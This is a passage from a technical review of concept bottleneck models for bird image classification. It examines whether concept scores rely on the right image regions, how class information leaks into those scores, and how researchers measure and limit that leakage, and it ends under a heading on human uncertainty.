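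Removing part of the picture avoids some of that doubt. In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) erased the head from a photograph, and the probability of "grey forehead" fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%. They also used the saliency maps to calculate a concept trustworthiness score. For each photograph that shows a concept, they draw a box of fixed size around the peak of the concept's map and check whether it contains the annotated body part. The score is the share of boxes that do, averaged over concepts. Standard CBMs failed on most concepts with all eight image networks tested. Huang and colleagues suspect the cause is average pooling, which averages the network's features over the whole picture before any concept is scored and so mixes features from the forehead with those from the belly.

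Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) define locality in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* A concept's local region is the smallest set of pixels that fully determines whether the concept is present, and a model respects locality if changes outside that region don't change the concept's score. They measure this with worst-case changes outside the region, with other images that have the same label for the concept, and with masks over the region of an unrelated concept. They also mask the concept's own region, which should change the score. According to Saralajew and colleagues, masking either the relevant region or an irrelevant one on CUB changed the concept accuracy of two CBM variants by at most 3.5 points.

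Lookup predicts small changes under both masks, because the evidence for the species is spread over the bird. When one part is hidden, the others still identify it. However, a masked photograph is unlike anything in the training data, so a network may react to the mask itself.

### How much the concepts reveal about the species

If a CBM's scores contained only information about the annotated concepts, its accuracy would be limited by how well those concepts separate the species. To estimate this limit, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the image-level concept labels instead of the photographs. The best classifier, a small neural network, identified 37.5% of the test birds correctly, while common CBMs reach 70% or more.

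Accuracy can exceed this figure because the labels contain mistakes and a network can detect degrees of redness in the photograph that a yes-or-no answer discards. The audit uses the figure as a rough reference and examines where the remaining accuracy comes from.

Some class information can bypass the scores. The researchers froze each model and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier given only the concept scores, to predict the species. With class-level labels, CEM was right 76.9% of the time and the probe 69.7%. A probe given CEM's concept vectors was right 75.0% of the time, so most of the information missing from the scores was in the vectors, which a person reading the scores doesn't see.

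For an ordinary joint CBM the gap was smaller, 72.6% against 69.0%, and rounding the scores to yes or no barely lowered the probe's accuracy. Most of this model's information about the species is therefore in the concept scores. With image-level labels, the scores contained less of this information, but the probe still reached 57.2%, well above the reference.

### Four possible routes

The audit identifies four design choices that could let class information into the scores. One is the receptive field, the area of the image that can influence a feature. In common networks such as ResNet50, this area covers most or all of the image, so the score for "brown wing" can depend on the head, the posture or the background.

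Class information also enters through shared features. A standard CBM computes all its concept scores from one list of features, and training favours features that help predict many concepts at once. Features that identify the species help predict all of them.

The length, or norm, of the feature vector could also matter. Call the vector g. The logit of concept j is the dot product of g with the concept's weight vector wⱼ, which by the definition of the cosine is

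sⱼ = wⱼ · g = ‖wⱼ‖ ‖g‖ cos θⱼ

where ‖ ‖ denotes length and θⱼ is the angle between the two vectors. Only cos θⱼ measures how well the features match this concept. The length ‖wⱼ‖ is the same for every photograph, and ‖g‖ is the same for every concept in a photograph. If ‖g‖ doubles and the direction stays the same, every logit doubles. Logits of 2 and −2 become 4 and −4, and the probabilities move from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.98 and 0.02.

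Many networks also add a constant to each logit, so a longer feature vector can change a concept's prediction from absent to present. With a constant of −3, a dot product of 2 gives a logit of −1 and a probability of 0.27. Doubling ‖g‖ without changing the direction of g gives a logit of 1 and a probability of 0.73. In this way, one long feature vector can make the network predict that many concepts are present at once.

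The remaining route is task supervision. In joint training, the class error also adjusts the concept detector, which favors any change to a score that helps identify the class. The 2021 saliency paper had already demonstrated this with single-concept models on knee x-rays. Predicting the arthritis grade from the true value of one concept gave a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80 of a grade, depending on the concept. Joint models with the same single concept had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so their one score carried much more information than the concept it was named after. The x-rays have image-level labels, so this route does not depend on CUB's voting.

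### Shrinking the patch

To compare the routes, Saralajew and colleagues built a series of models from one template. Each model compares a concept's vector with the features at every position in the picture and takes the highest cosine similarity as the concept score. A linear probe then predicts the species from the frozen scores alone. Most of the models use BagNet, which computes each feature from a square patch 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide. All the models in the table learned from class-level labels.

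| Image network | Features | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | separate for each concept | concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | separate | concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | separate | concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | separate | concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| ResNet50 | shared | concepts only | 82.5% | 64.7% |
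| BagNet, 33 pixels | shared | concepts only | 77.2% | 20.6% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | separate | joint | 70.6% | 55.0% |

The receptive field makes the largest difference. Moving from ResNet50 to 33-pixel patches lowers species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only 5. The comparison is less clean with still smaller patches, because a 9-pixel patch cannot show a wing pattern or the shape of a beak, so the scores lose legitimate information as well. The authors note that swapping the network may change more than the patch size, and that they did not test every combination of settings.

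Joint training raises the probe's accuracy at identifying species using the concept scores from 43% to 55%, while the scores' accuracy on their own concept labels falls from 90% to 71%. Since the network and the patches stay the same, this is good evidence that task supervision is one way class information enters the scores.

Sharing features lowered the probe's accuracy with both networks, so the table does not support shared features as a source of class information. Saralajew and colleagues explain that, under cosine scoring, one feature vector can be close to two concepts, such as the colour and the pattern of a wing, only if the concepts' own vectors are close to each other. They treat separate features as a condition for usable scores.

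The evidence on norms is also weak. Every model in the table uses cosine scoring, so the sweep does not test this route. The audit's evidence comes from a separate experiment with a standard CBM, in which photographs with longer feature vectors had more saturated concepts, meaning scores at the extreme of their range (correlation 0.575). Fixing ‖g‖ at 1 removed the correlation, but the average length of the weight vectors grew from 0.98 to 4.30, which partly compensated for the fixed feature length. Fixing both lengths ended the saturation and cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, with almost no loss of concept accuracy.

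The authors infer that the length ‖g‖ carries class information, but a single number per photograph can hardly distinguish 200 species. The table also includes a ResNet50 with shared features and cosine scoring, and its scores still give 64.7% accuracy. The collapse to 3.4% therefore probably has another cause, perhaps a label head that learns poorly from logits confined between −1 and 1.

With 33-pixel patches, separate features, cosine scoring and no joint training, species accuracy from the scores is 43% under class-level labels and 25% under image-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues consider both figures to be within a band around the 37.5% reference, but they do not specify the band's width. The reference also comes from image-level labels, for which the model's accuracy is 12 points lower. The result is compatible with scores that carry little information beyond the concepts, but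 it does not closely match the reference.

### The head stands in for the rest of the bird

Using small patches limits which part of the image can affect a score, but that part may still be the wrong one. Each BagNet score comes from one patch, so Saralajew and colleagues could identify that patch exactly, without saliency maps. They checked whether its centre was within about 34 pixels of the body part named by the concept. The table gives the share of patches that met this test.

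| Body part | Class-level labels | Image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and beak | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

When trained on class-level labels, the model scores body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head. Every photograph of a species has the same labels, so the best patch for predicting "brown wing" is whichever one best identifies the species, and in birds that is often the head. Image-level labels make the head less useful for this, because the wing label can differ between two photographs of the same species with equally clear heads.

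Image-level labels do not solve the problem. In a stricter test, the patch had to be closer to the right part than to another part with the same attribute, as when a model scores both "brown wing" and "brown back". The success rate was 52% with class-level labels and 57% with image-level labels, where chance is 50%. Some of the misses may be because tails and legs are small and at the edge of the bird, and BagNet's grid of positions is coarse. The test also covers only concepts that the model correctly scored as present, so it does not examine the evidence behind false positives, which include many of the scores that puzzle readers.

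### Blurring the part

For models without local features, the audit uses occlusion. The researchers blurred the body part that a concept refers to and measured how far the score fell, then did the same with random patches and unrelated parts. In the BagNet model with all the restrictions, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the right part lowered the score by 0.437 on average, 0.355 more than blurring a random patch did. Scores for head concepts fell by 0.755 when the head was blurred, compared with only 0.135 for other concepts when their own part was blurred.

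CEM's concept scores run from 0 to 1. Blurring the part a concept describes lowered its score by only 0.034, which was 0.017 more than a random blur and 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part. Yet blurring the described part changed CEM's predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A person comparing the concept scores before and after the blur would be unlikely to learn why the prediction changed.

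The authors advise against comparing the two models' drops directly, because their networks, image crops and score scales differ. The probability scale may also make CEM look more rigid than it is. If a logit falls from 6 to 4, the probability only falls from 0.998 to 0.982, so CEM's logits could respond noticeably to the blur while its probabilities hardly change.

The audit covers one dataset and one set of 112 concepts. It does not test interventions, but it does suggest why they might fail. If the label head has learned to treat the "curved beak" score as a sign of the species, a person who corrects the score after looking at the beak gives the label head a different kind of information from what it was trained on.

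### Supervising the region behind the score

Since concept labels do not specify where the evidence is, a natural remedy is to add that information. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, do this in a model called EA-CBM. For each concept, it computes a map with one value for each position in the picture, and the concept score is the average of the map. During training, three extra penalties apply to photographs with annotated regions:

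- Matching: the features inside the region should fit the right concept better than any other concept.
- Grounding: the map should be positive inside the region and negative outside it.
- Perturbation: blurring the region should lower the score more than blurring a similar area elsewhere on the object.

CUB has no outlines of body parts, so the researchers used squares around the annotated part locations. They trained the model on image-level labels for all 312 attributes, and once trained, it needs only the photograph as input.

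The next table shows how the penalties affect EA-CBM on CUB. The first measure is an adapted concept trustworthiness score. The second is how often removing the right part lowers the concept score more than removing other areas does, so about 50% would be no better than chance. Concept mAP (mean average precision) measures how well the scores rank photographs with a concept above those without it.

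| Penalties | Peak near the part | Removing the part matters more | Concept mAP | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 66.3% | 32.8% | 86.2% |
| Matching and grounding | 98.2% | 66.6% | 32.1% | 86.1% |
| Perturbation only | 23.5% | 95.2% | 32.9% | 86.5% |
| All three | 98.4% | 96.1% | 32.0% | 85.9% |

Matching and grounding move the peak of the saliency map to the right part almost every time, but they don't make the score depend more on that part. This is possible because the underlying network, a vision transformer, mixes information from the whole picture into the features at each position. A map can peak on the wing while the information comes from the head, so a map that highlights the right place is poor evidence of grounding. Only the perturbation penalty makes the score depend on the part, and on its own it hardly moves the peak.

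CEM scored 67.7% on the same removal test, in which Yan and colleagues measured changes in logits. CEM's scores therefore respond to the relevant part to some extent, and the tiny drop in the audit was probably partly due to the probability scale.

Both of EA-CBM's high results should be discounted somewhat, because the model's training objectives resemble the tests. The removal test fills the region with a plain colour, a modest change from the blurred mixture used in training. The peak test is lenient, since it accepts any peak whose surrounding 90-by-90-pixel window contains the part, and this window covers about 16% of the picture. The gains also depend on the network. With CLIP's ResNet50 in place of the vision transformer, the peak measure was 76.2% and species accuracy was 54.3%, while a linear classifier on the same network's features had a species accuracy of 67.1%.

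Location labels help even when only a few photographs have them. With regions marked on only 200 CUB photographs, 5% of the training set, the peak measure was already 81.7%. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) describes a model that assigns each concept to one body part in advance. With part locations for well under 1% of the training photographs, it reached about three quarters of the pointing accuracy it achieved with locations for all of them. Its species accuracy barely changed with the number of locations, just as EA-CBM's barely changed with the penalties, so species accuracy doesn't show whether scores come from the right place.

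Region supervision also leaves much of the class information in the scores. EA-CBM still trains on the class error, and its species accuracy stays at about 86%. The 37.5% reference is for 112 concepts, not 312, but scores that identify the species this well probably still contain information beyond the concepts they are named for.

There is also little sign that the penalties lower the scores of absent concepts. The peak and removal tests use only photographs in which an annotator saw the concept, so they don't test this. Concept mAP also counts photographs without the concept, and it was about 32% both with and without the penalties.

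## Measuring leakage and entanglement in concept scores

A "red wing" score can contain information beyond whether the wing is red, even when the score is based on the wing. This extra information is called leakage if it is about the species and entanglement if it is about another concept. Researchers have proposed several measures of both, and two measures can give opposite results for the same model.

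### Two species in one score

In an invented example, a test set has the same number of photographs of each of four species, and a model gives all photographs within a species the same "red wing" score.

| Species | True label, "red wing" | True label, "crest" | "Red wing" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern cardinal | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Summer tanager | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Scarlet tanager | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
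| American crow | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the score classifies the wing correctly in every photograph. But the score also differs between the two red-winged species, and a linear label head can use this difference. Suppose the head fixes the cardinal's class score at 0 and computes the summer tanager's as 20c − 13.3, where c is the "red wing" score. The tanager's class score is then −0.9 for a photograph of a cardinal and 0.9 for one of a summer tanager, so the head classifies both correctly.

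An explanation would list "red wing" as a reason to choose the tanager over the cardinal, although both birds have red wings. Interventions also go wrong. If a person confirms that a cardinal's wing is red and sets the score to 1, the tanager's class score rises to 6.7 and the correct prediction becomes wrong.

The difference between 0.62 and 0.71 may have a cause other than leakage, such as the tanager's wings actually looking redder. A yes-or-no label doesn't record how red the wings look, so a measure that compares scores with labels also counts this kind of difference as leakage.

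According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), the 2021 saliency paper first demonstrated leakage, in jointly trained models, and Mahinpei and colleagues then found it under sequential training. The second finding was more surprising because a sequentially trained concept detector never receives the class error. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) credits Mahinpei and colleagues with showing that graded scores are enough to let the label head pick up information about other concepts or the class.

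Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the difference between 0.62 and 0.71. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues proposed a model that predicts rounded concepts one after another, each depending on the earlier ones. Rounding limits the information in each score, but the scores together can still identify a species. Eight yes-or-no scores can distinguish 256 species, and CUB models output 112 scores. If a network's wrong answers form a pattern that depends on the species, a label head can learn that pattern. In the CUB audit, rounding an ordinary joint model's scores barely reduced how well a probe could identify the species from them.

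### Leakage as excess information

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information. I(a; b) is the number of bits by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the class y before anything else is known. Let cⱼ be the score for concept j and cⱼ* its true label. The concept-task leakage (CTL) of the concept is

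CTLⱼ = max(0, [I(cⱼ; y) − I(cⱼ*; y)] / H(y))

and a model's CTL is the average over its concepts.

With four equally common species, H(y) is 2 bits. The true "red wing" label splits them into two pairs, which gives 1 bit of information about the species. The score identifies the species completely in half of the photographs (2 bits) and narrows it down to a pair in the other half (1 bit), for an average of 1.5 bits. The CTL is therefore (1.5 − 1)/2, or 0.25. After rounding, the score gives 1 bit and the CTL is 0.

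Interconcept leakage (ICL) applies the same idea to pairs of concepts. In the example, the true "red wing" label gives 0.31 bits about whether the bird has a crest. The score gives the full 0.81 bits, because only cardinals score 0.62, so the excess is 0.5 bits. Definitions vary slightly. Espinosa Zarlenga compares one concept's score with another concept's true label, as here, while *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which proposes synthetic benchmarks for CBMs, compares two predicted concepts.

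Parisini and colleagues used such scores to look for causes of leakage. Models trained on an incomplete set of concepts leaked more in 14 of 15 model types. Leakage also increased in 7 of 9 types when the label head was too simple for the task. For example, if a class has either a crest or a red breast but never both, no linear head can compute this rule from accurate yes-or-no scores. Training then tends to distort the concept scores until a linear head can use them. Giving the concept labels more weight generally did not compensate for this.

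One of CTL's limitations is that it measures one concept at a time, so it misses information that exists only in combinations of concepts. Suppose two rounded scores are each 0 or 1 at random, but they always agree for cardinals and disagree for tanagers. The two scores together determine the species, even though neither provides any information about it alone.

CTL also misses species lookup when the labels are class-level, because the scores then match the labels exactly.

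CTL also does not detect when a label head bypasses the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* reports a CTL of 0.052 for a standard CBM, 0.098 for CEM and 0.002 for ECBM. ECBM's CTL is low because it predicts the class from the image, not from its concepts. These values come from a single training run.

Finally, graded scores make mutual information hard to estimate. If every test photograph has a slightly different score, then in a naive count each score appears to identify its photograph, and therefore the species. Researchers have to group or smooth the scores, and the estimate depends partly on how they do it.

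### Measures based on classifiers and matching

Several early tests gave a classifier only concepts that were irrelevant to the class and checked how well it still predicted the class. This requires someone to know which concepts are irrelevant. Debole and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing scores with true labels at every stage. Their measure, LEAK, works as follows:

1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, weakest first.
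2. Train one linear classifier on the true labels of the first ℓ concepts and another on the model's scores for them.
3. Subtract the first classifier's F1 score from the second's. F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.
4. Repeat for every ℓ, average the gaps while counting negative ones as zero, and divide by the largest average gap possible.

A value of 0 means that the scores never beat the true labels. The journal version of the paper (2026) adds a test on simulated data with 16 concepts, four of which determine the class. LEAK was 0.02 for random scores, 0.001 for noisy copies of the true values, and between 0.58 and 0.96, depending on the noise, for scores that encoded the class directly. When the researchers mixed the concepts together, LEAK was about 0.6 whether the mixing was light or complete, so it detects this kind of entanglement but does not show how strong it is.

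LEAK can also be low for reasons other than an absence of leakage. Debole and colleagues warn that a model that predicts classes poorly will tend to have small gaps. Their classifiers are linear, so they can miss information that the scores encode nonlinearly. The gap will also be small if the true labels already identify the class almost perfectly, because no scores can do much better.

DCI disentanglement measures how far each score concerns a single concept. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, predicts every true concept from all the scores and reports how useful each score was. For score i, let Pᵢⱼ be the share of its usefulness that goes to concept j. With k concepts, its disentanglement is

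Dᵢ = 1 + Pᵢ₁ logₖ Pᵢ₁ + Pᵢ₂ logₖ Pᵢ₂ + …

A score that is useful for only one concept gets 1, and one that is equally useful for all of them gets 0. Values in between depend on the size of the vocabulary, so a score that is equally useful for two concepts gets 0.5 in a vocabulary of four but 0.85 in a vocabulary of 112. The measure also does not detect class information from outside the vocabulary, such as the background, and it can give low values to accurate scores for concepts that naturally occur together. Debole and colleagues therefore also use an impurity score, which compares the relations among the predicted concepts with those among the true ones.

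CBM-Bench, the benchmark by Alshami and colleagues, adds a purity gap. For each true concept c* and each score c, it computes the variation of information, H(c*|c) + H(c|c*), which is zero when each determines the other. The agreement between them is 1/(1 + this distance). The purity gap is the agreement of a true concept's best-matching score minus the agreement of its second-best, averaged over the true concepts.

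Purity partly reflects how common the concepts are, even when the scores copy the labels perfectly. If the concepts are independent and each appears in half of the images, the best agreement for perfect scores, measured in bits, is 1 and the second best is 1/3, so purity is 0.67. If each concept appears in only 5% of the images, purity falls to 0.36. Swapping the "crest" and "red wing" scores would also leave purity unchanged, because the best-matching score doesn't have to be the one with the right name.

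### Expert labels against vision-language models

Debole and colleagues compared a standard CBM trained on expert labels with three models that get their concept information from vision-language models. LaBo (from *Language in a Bottle*) and Label-free CBM use CLIP scores, while VLG-CBM uses an object detector's yes-or-no labels.

The original versions of these models use different vocabularies, from a few hundred concepts to thousands. To remove this difference, the researchers gave every model the same expert vocabulary for each dataset:

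- Shapes3d has computer-generated scenes and 42 concepts. The task is to decide whether the scene contains a red pill.
- CelebA has portraits of celebrities and 39 concepts. The task is to predict the recorded gender.
- CUB has 200 bird species and 112 concepts.

The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Dataset | Model | Class F1 | Concept AUC | LEAK | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
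| Shapes3d | Expert-label CBM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | Expert-label CBM | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| CUB | Expert-label CBM | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
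| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

A concept bottleneck model can predict classes well even when its concept scores are poor. On Shapes3d, Label-free CBM nearly matches the expert-label model at finding red pills, but its concept scores are far less accurate and much more entangled.

The concept AUC values are odd because chance is 0.5 for an ordinary AUC, so 0.25 would mean the scores usually rank images in the wrong order. The values would make more sense as areas under a precision-recall curve, for which chance equals the concept's frequency. Every Shapes3d scene shows exactly five of the 42 concepts (one each for floor colour, wall colour, object colour, size and shape), so chance would be about 0.12. Under either interpretation, the expert-label CBM has the best concept scores on all three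 datasets.

Label-free CBM has low LEAK values on CUB even though its scores leak information about the species. The scores rank the named concepts poorly but identify the species almost as well as the expert-label model's scores do, so their information about the species must come from something other than accurate concepts. LEAK does not detect this because it uses expert labels for comparison, and Debole and colleagues say those labels are sufficient to infer the species.

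Another test gives the opposite result. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes retraining models after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so the labels are unrelated to the image or its class. A model without leakage should then be unable to predict the class. The paper concludes that Label-free CBM leaks strongly, because its label head uses class information in the graded activations.

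The networks used for CUB may add to the problem. All the models except LaBo start from a network already trained to recognise the 200 species. In the expert-label CBM, a linear layer computes the concepts from this network's 200 outputs, one per species. This makes it easy for the concept scores to carry species information.

On CelebA, the expert-label CBM and LaBo had almost the same LEAK, but most of the expert-label model's leakage came from a few concepts, notably "big lips" and "bald", while LaBo leaked a little through every concept. A fifth model, trained on yes-or-no answers from the vision-language model LLaVA, had a LEAK of 0.99. This would mean that the linear classifiers averaged an F1 of at least 0.99, even though some of them received only a few concepts. That is hard to accept, because the model's own F1 with all the concepts was 0.95.

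The preprint and the journal version report the same results but interpret them differently. The 2025 preprint concluded that models supervised by vision-language models tend to be less interpretable than ordinary CBMs. The journal version keeps this conclusion but adds that leakage is comparable, depending on the dataset, and that the results show no direct correlation between annotation quality and leakage. Across 75 trained models, concept AUC correlated strongly with disentanglement (0.86), and LEAK correlated with class F1 (0.64, and 0.97 on CUB alone). The study's evidence against vision-language supervision is therefore more about inaccurate and entangled concepts than about leakage.

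### CBM-Bench

Alshami and colleagues applied their measures to six models trained on human concept labels, all with a ResNet50. Three are "soft" models, which pass graded representations to the label head: a standard CBM, CEM and a newer variant called MCBM. The other three are "hard" models, which pass rounded concepts: the autoregressive model of Havasi and colleagues and two versions of a stochastic CBM, which also models how concepts vary together.

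Besides CUB, the benchmark uses PartImageNet, with 40 part concepts for 158 classes, and a subset of Pascal-Part, with 89 part concepts for 20 classes. The last column below gives the share of a concept's Grad-CAM saliency map that falls inside the annotated region.

| Dataset | Class accuracy, hard models | Class accuracy, soft models | Class accuracy, network without concepts | Saliency inside the region |
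|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% | 26–40% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% | 11–17% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% | 6–7% |

The clearest case of leakage is on PartImageNet. A classifier given the true concept labels identifies the class only about 12% of the time, because 40 coarse parts such as "bird head" and "car body" cannot separate 158 classes. The standard CBM, which has one graded score per concept, reaches 99% accuracy on the concepts and 71% on the classes. Most of the information it uses to choose the class is therefore not in the named concepts, and concept accuracy does not detect this.

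The hard models show almost no CTL on any dataset, and the soft models show more, especially on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. Increasing the weight of the concept labels in training reduced leakage on PartImageNet but made little difference on CUB.

The zero for hard models on CUB is almost inevitable because the benchmark uses class-level labels for that dataset. Each ground-truth label therefore already provides as much information about the species as any yes-or-no answer of the same frequency can.

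Alshami and colleagues take another test in the benchmark as a sign that hard models, like soft ones, memorise the list of concepts for each class. The test uses synthetic bird images in which one attribute has been replaced by another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of the images and stopped predicting the old one in 50% to 61%. Hard models did about as badly as soft ones.

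Hard models also had higher purity on all three datasets. The formula may explain part of this difference, since small variations in a graded score raise H(c|c*) even when they are meaningless.

The saliency results depend heavily on the method. On CUB, another method, Guided Grad-CAM, puts 53% to 68% of the map inside the region, and the model rankings from different methods hardly agree. The regions for CUB also appear to be outlines of the whole bird, in which case the test doesn't check whether a "wing" score comes from the wing. The low values on the other two datasets are partly due to small parts, such as beaks in Pascal-Part, which cover less than 1% of the picture on average.

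The benchmark adds CTL, the share of saliency outside the region, and the lack of purity into a single "intervention risk" score, which Alshami and colleagues call a heuristic. The score uses no results from actual interventions, so it is better to read its three parts separately.

None of these leakage measures examines the network's internal features. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, group a network's filters by how similarly they respond, then check whether each group serves one concept and whether each concept depends mainly on one group. On CUB, a standard CBM and CEM had nearly the same concept accuracy (90.8% and 91.5%), but their combined scores on these two checks were 0.50 and 0.36. These values come from single training runs, and filters that score well can still respond to the wrong part of the bird.

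### Is some leakage harmless?

The PartImageNet results also show a drawback of preventing leakage, because the hard models are nearly useless there. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that most real vocabularies are incomplete, like PartImageNet's, because nobody can list and label every concept a task needs. If "scales" is missing, a model limited to the named concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. Some leakage is then necessary, and Espinosa Zarlenga calls it benign if the model stays accurate and still responds well to corrections.

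Espinosa Zarlenga also answers the claim that leakage makes a model uninterpretable. He argues that the claim is hard to test without a definition of interpretability, and that with an incomplete vocabulary even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. The second point is doubtful for a strict linear CBM. If the scores carry only information about their concepts, the scores' contributions account for everything the model used, even if its predictions are poor. On safety, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leaked information can include misleading cues but points out that neural networks in general have this problem.

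Leakage is benign only if the extra information is in the right place. A hybrid CBM adds unnamed numbers, z, next to the concept scores, and the paper sets two conditions for such a model. Sufficiency means that z contains whatever the image reveals about the class beyond the concepts. Localisation means that information about a named concept stays in that concept's score and does not spread into z. A standard CBM has no z, so any extra information must be in the named scores, and a person who corrects a score also erases the extra information in it. To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the model to predict well when all its concept scores are replaced with their true values.

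In their reply, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), who include Espinosa Zarlenga, prove that the two conditions are not enough. They construct cases in which localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, yet correcting the concepts increases the expected error by an arbitrarily large amount.

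Correcting a concept score can make the prediction wrong because the label head uses z and the concept scores together. Suppose a network often gives scarlet tanagers a "red wing" score of 1 by mistake, and always sets z to 2 when it does. The label head learns that z = 2 means "scarlet tanager" when the score is 1 and "crow" when the score is 0. When a person corrects the tanager's score to 0, z stays at 2, and the prediction changes from scarlet tanager to crow.

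In practice, people correct a few concepts and leave the rest. Verghese and colleagues define the harm of correcting a set of concepts as the average error afterwards minus the average error before. In their experiments, models with less complete concept vocabularies tended to suffer more harm. Training for the case where every concept is correct reduced the harm from complete corrections but did not reliably prevent harm from partial ones, so they added a penalty for each step where correcting one more concept increases the error. With both training goals, partial corrections caused harm much less often and to a lesser degree, while class and concept accuracy stayed about the same.

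## Visual concepts on which people disagree, and models that express the doubt

Measures of leakage compare concept scores with true labels, which assumes that each concept has a true yes-or-no answer for each photograph. For some concepts, informed people disagree about the answer, and for others nobody can tell from the photograph. A score of 0.5 may be reasonable in either case, but readers can't tell from the number alone what caused it.

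### Four sources of ambiguity

Many visual words have vague boundaries, so people who see the same thing may apply them differently. A beak slightly longer than the bird's head is "long" to some people and ordinary to others, and its colour may lie between orange and red.

In other photographs, the meaning of the word is clear but the evidence is missing. A branch may hide the bird's tail, or the bird may be so far away that its eye covers only two pixels. An expert who recognises the species can guess the eye colour without seeing it.

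Some descriptions depend on a comparison or on expertise. It is hard to tell whether "large bird" applies in a close-up against the sky, because there is nothing to compare the bird with. "All-purpose beak", one of CUB's concepts, means little to anyone who hasn't learned the standard beak types.

A word can also have two senses. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) turns an ordinary image classifier into a CBM by mapping its image features into the space of a text encoder. A concept's score is the similarity between its text and the mapped image, and its weight for a class is the similarity between its text and the class name. With the 20,000 most common English words as the vocabulary, the model linked the class "drake", a male duck, to "Rihanna", "Robbie" and "lyric", because the encoder associates the word with the musician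 Drake. It linked the parrot "African grey" to "Ethiopian", "Tanzania", "purple" and "blue".

According to Sammani and colleagues, these wrong associations make up only about 0.01% of the prediction score, and correct concepts such as "duck" still appear near the top. But if 20,000 concepts contributed equally to the score, each would account for 0.005%, so even a concept with a tiny share can be prominent in an explanation. The problem is milder when the vocabulary is written for the dataset. It also occurs in CBMs that use CLIP.

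More data or a better detector helps with only some of these cases. Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more data could remove it, and aleatoric if it would remain. If a branch hides the tail, resolving the doubt takes another photograph, and if the eye is tiny, it takes a sharper one. Asking more people whether a beak is "long" gives a more precise estimate of how many think so, but they will still disagree until someone defines the term, for example as "longer than the head". Expert annotators can settle the beak type, and an object of known size can help settle whether the bird is large. More duck photographs won't change how a fixed text encoder embeds "drake", but rewording the concept as "male duck" will change the embedding. The people who build a vocabulary can also leave out ambiguous concepts.

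### How sure CUB's annotators were

CUB's annotators answered 28 questions about each photograph and rated their certainty on each one as "not visible", "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". These ratings explain little of the disagreement between CUB's class-level and image-level labels, which match only about 82% of the time.

Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* that the ratings also don't show what probability an annotator meant by "probably". With only one rating per question, they don't show which options were in doubt either. A person may be certain that a beak is not rounded but unable to choose between "dagger-shaped" and "pointed". The researchers call this narrow uncertainty, as opposed to broad uncertainty, where every option is in doubt.

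Even so, the certainty ratings contain useful information. Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026), in *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, gave three language models a list of the attributes an annotator had marked in a photograph and asked which of seven, eight or nine species it showed. The models did not see the photograph. Adding the annotator's certainty about each attribute raised macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over species) by 1.95 to 7.84 points in all nine comparisons. Two vision-language models that received the photograph gained at most 2.07 points.

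But the ratings hardly predicted whether a model's answer would be right, with an AUC of 0.56 for one model and 0.47 for another, both close to chance. The ratings therefore seem to help a model weigh attributes against each other without showing which photographs are difficult. A control experiment supports this. On photographs of scenes, Chatterjee and colleagues used scores from a vision-language model in place of human ratings, and most of the benefit disappeared when they attached the scores to the wrong attributes.

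### Asking people for probabilities

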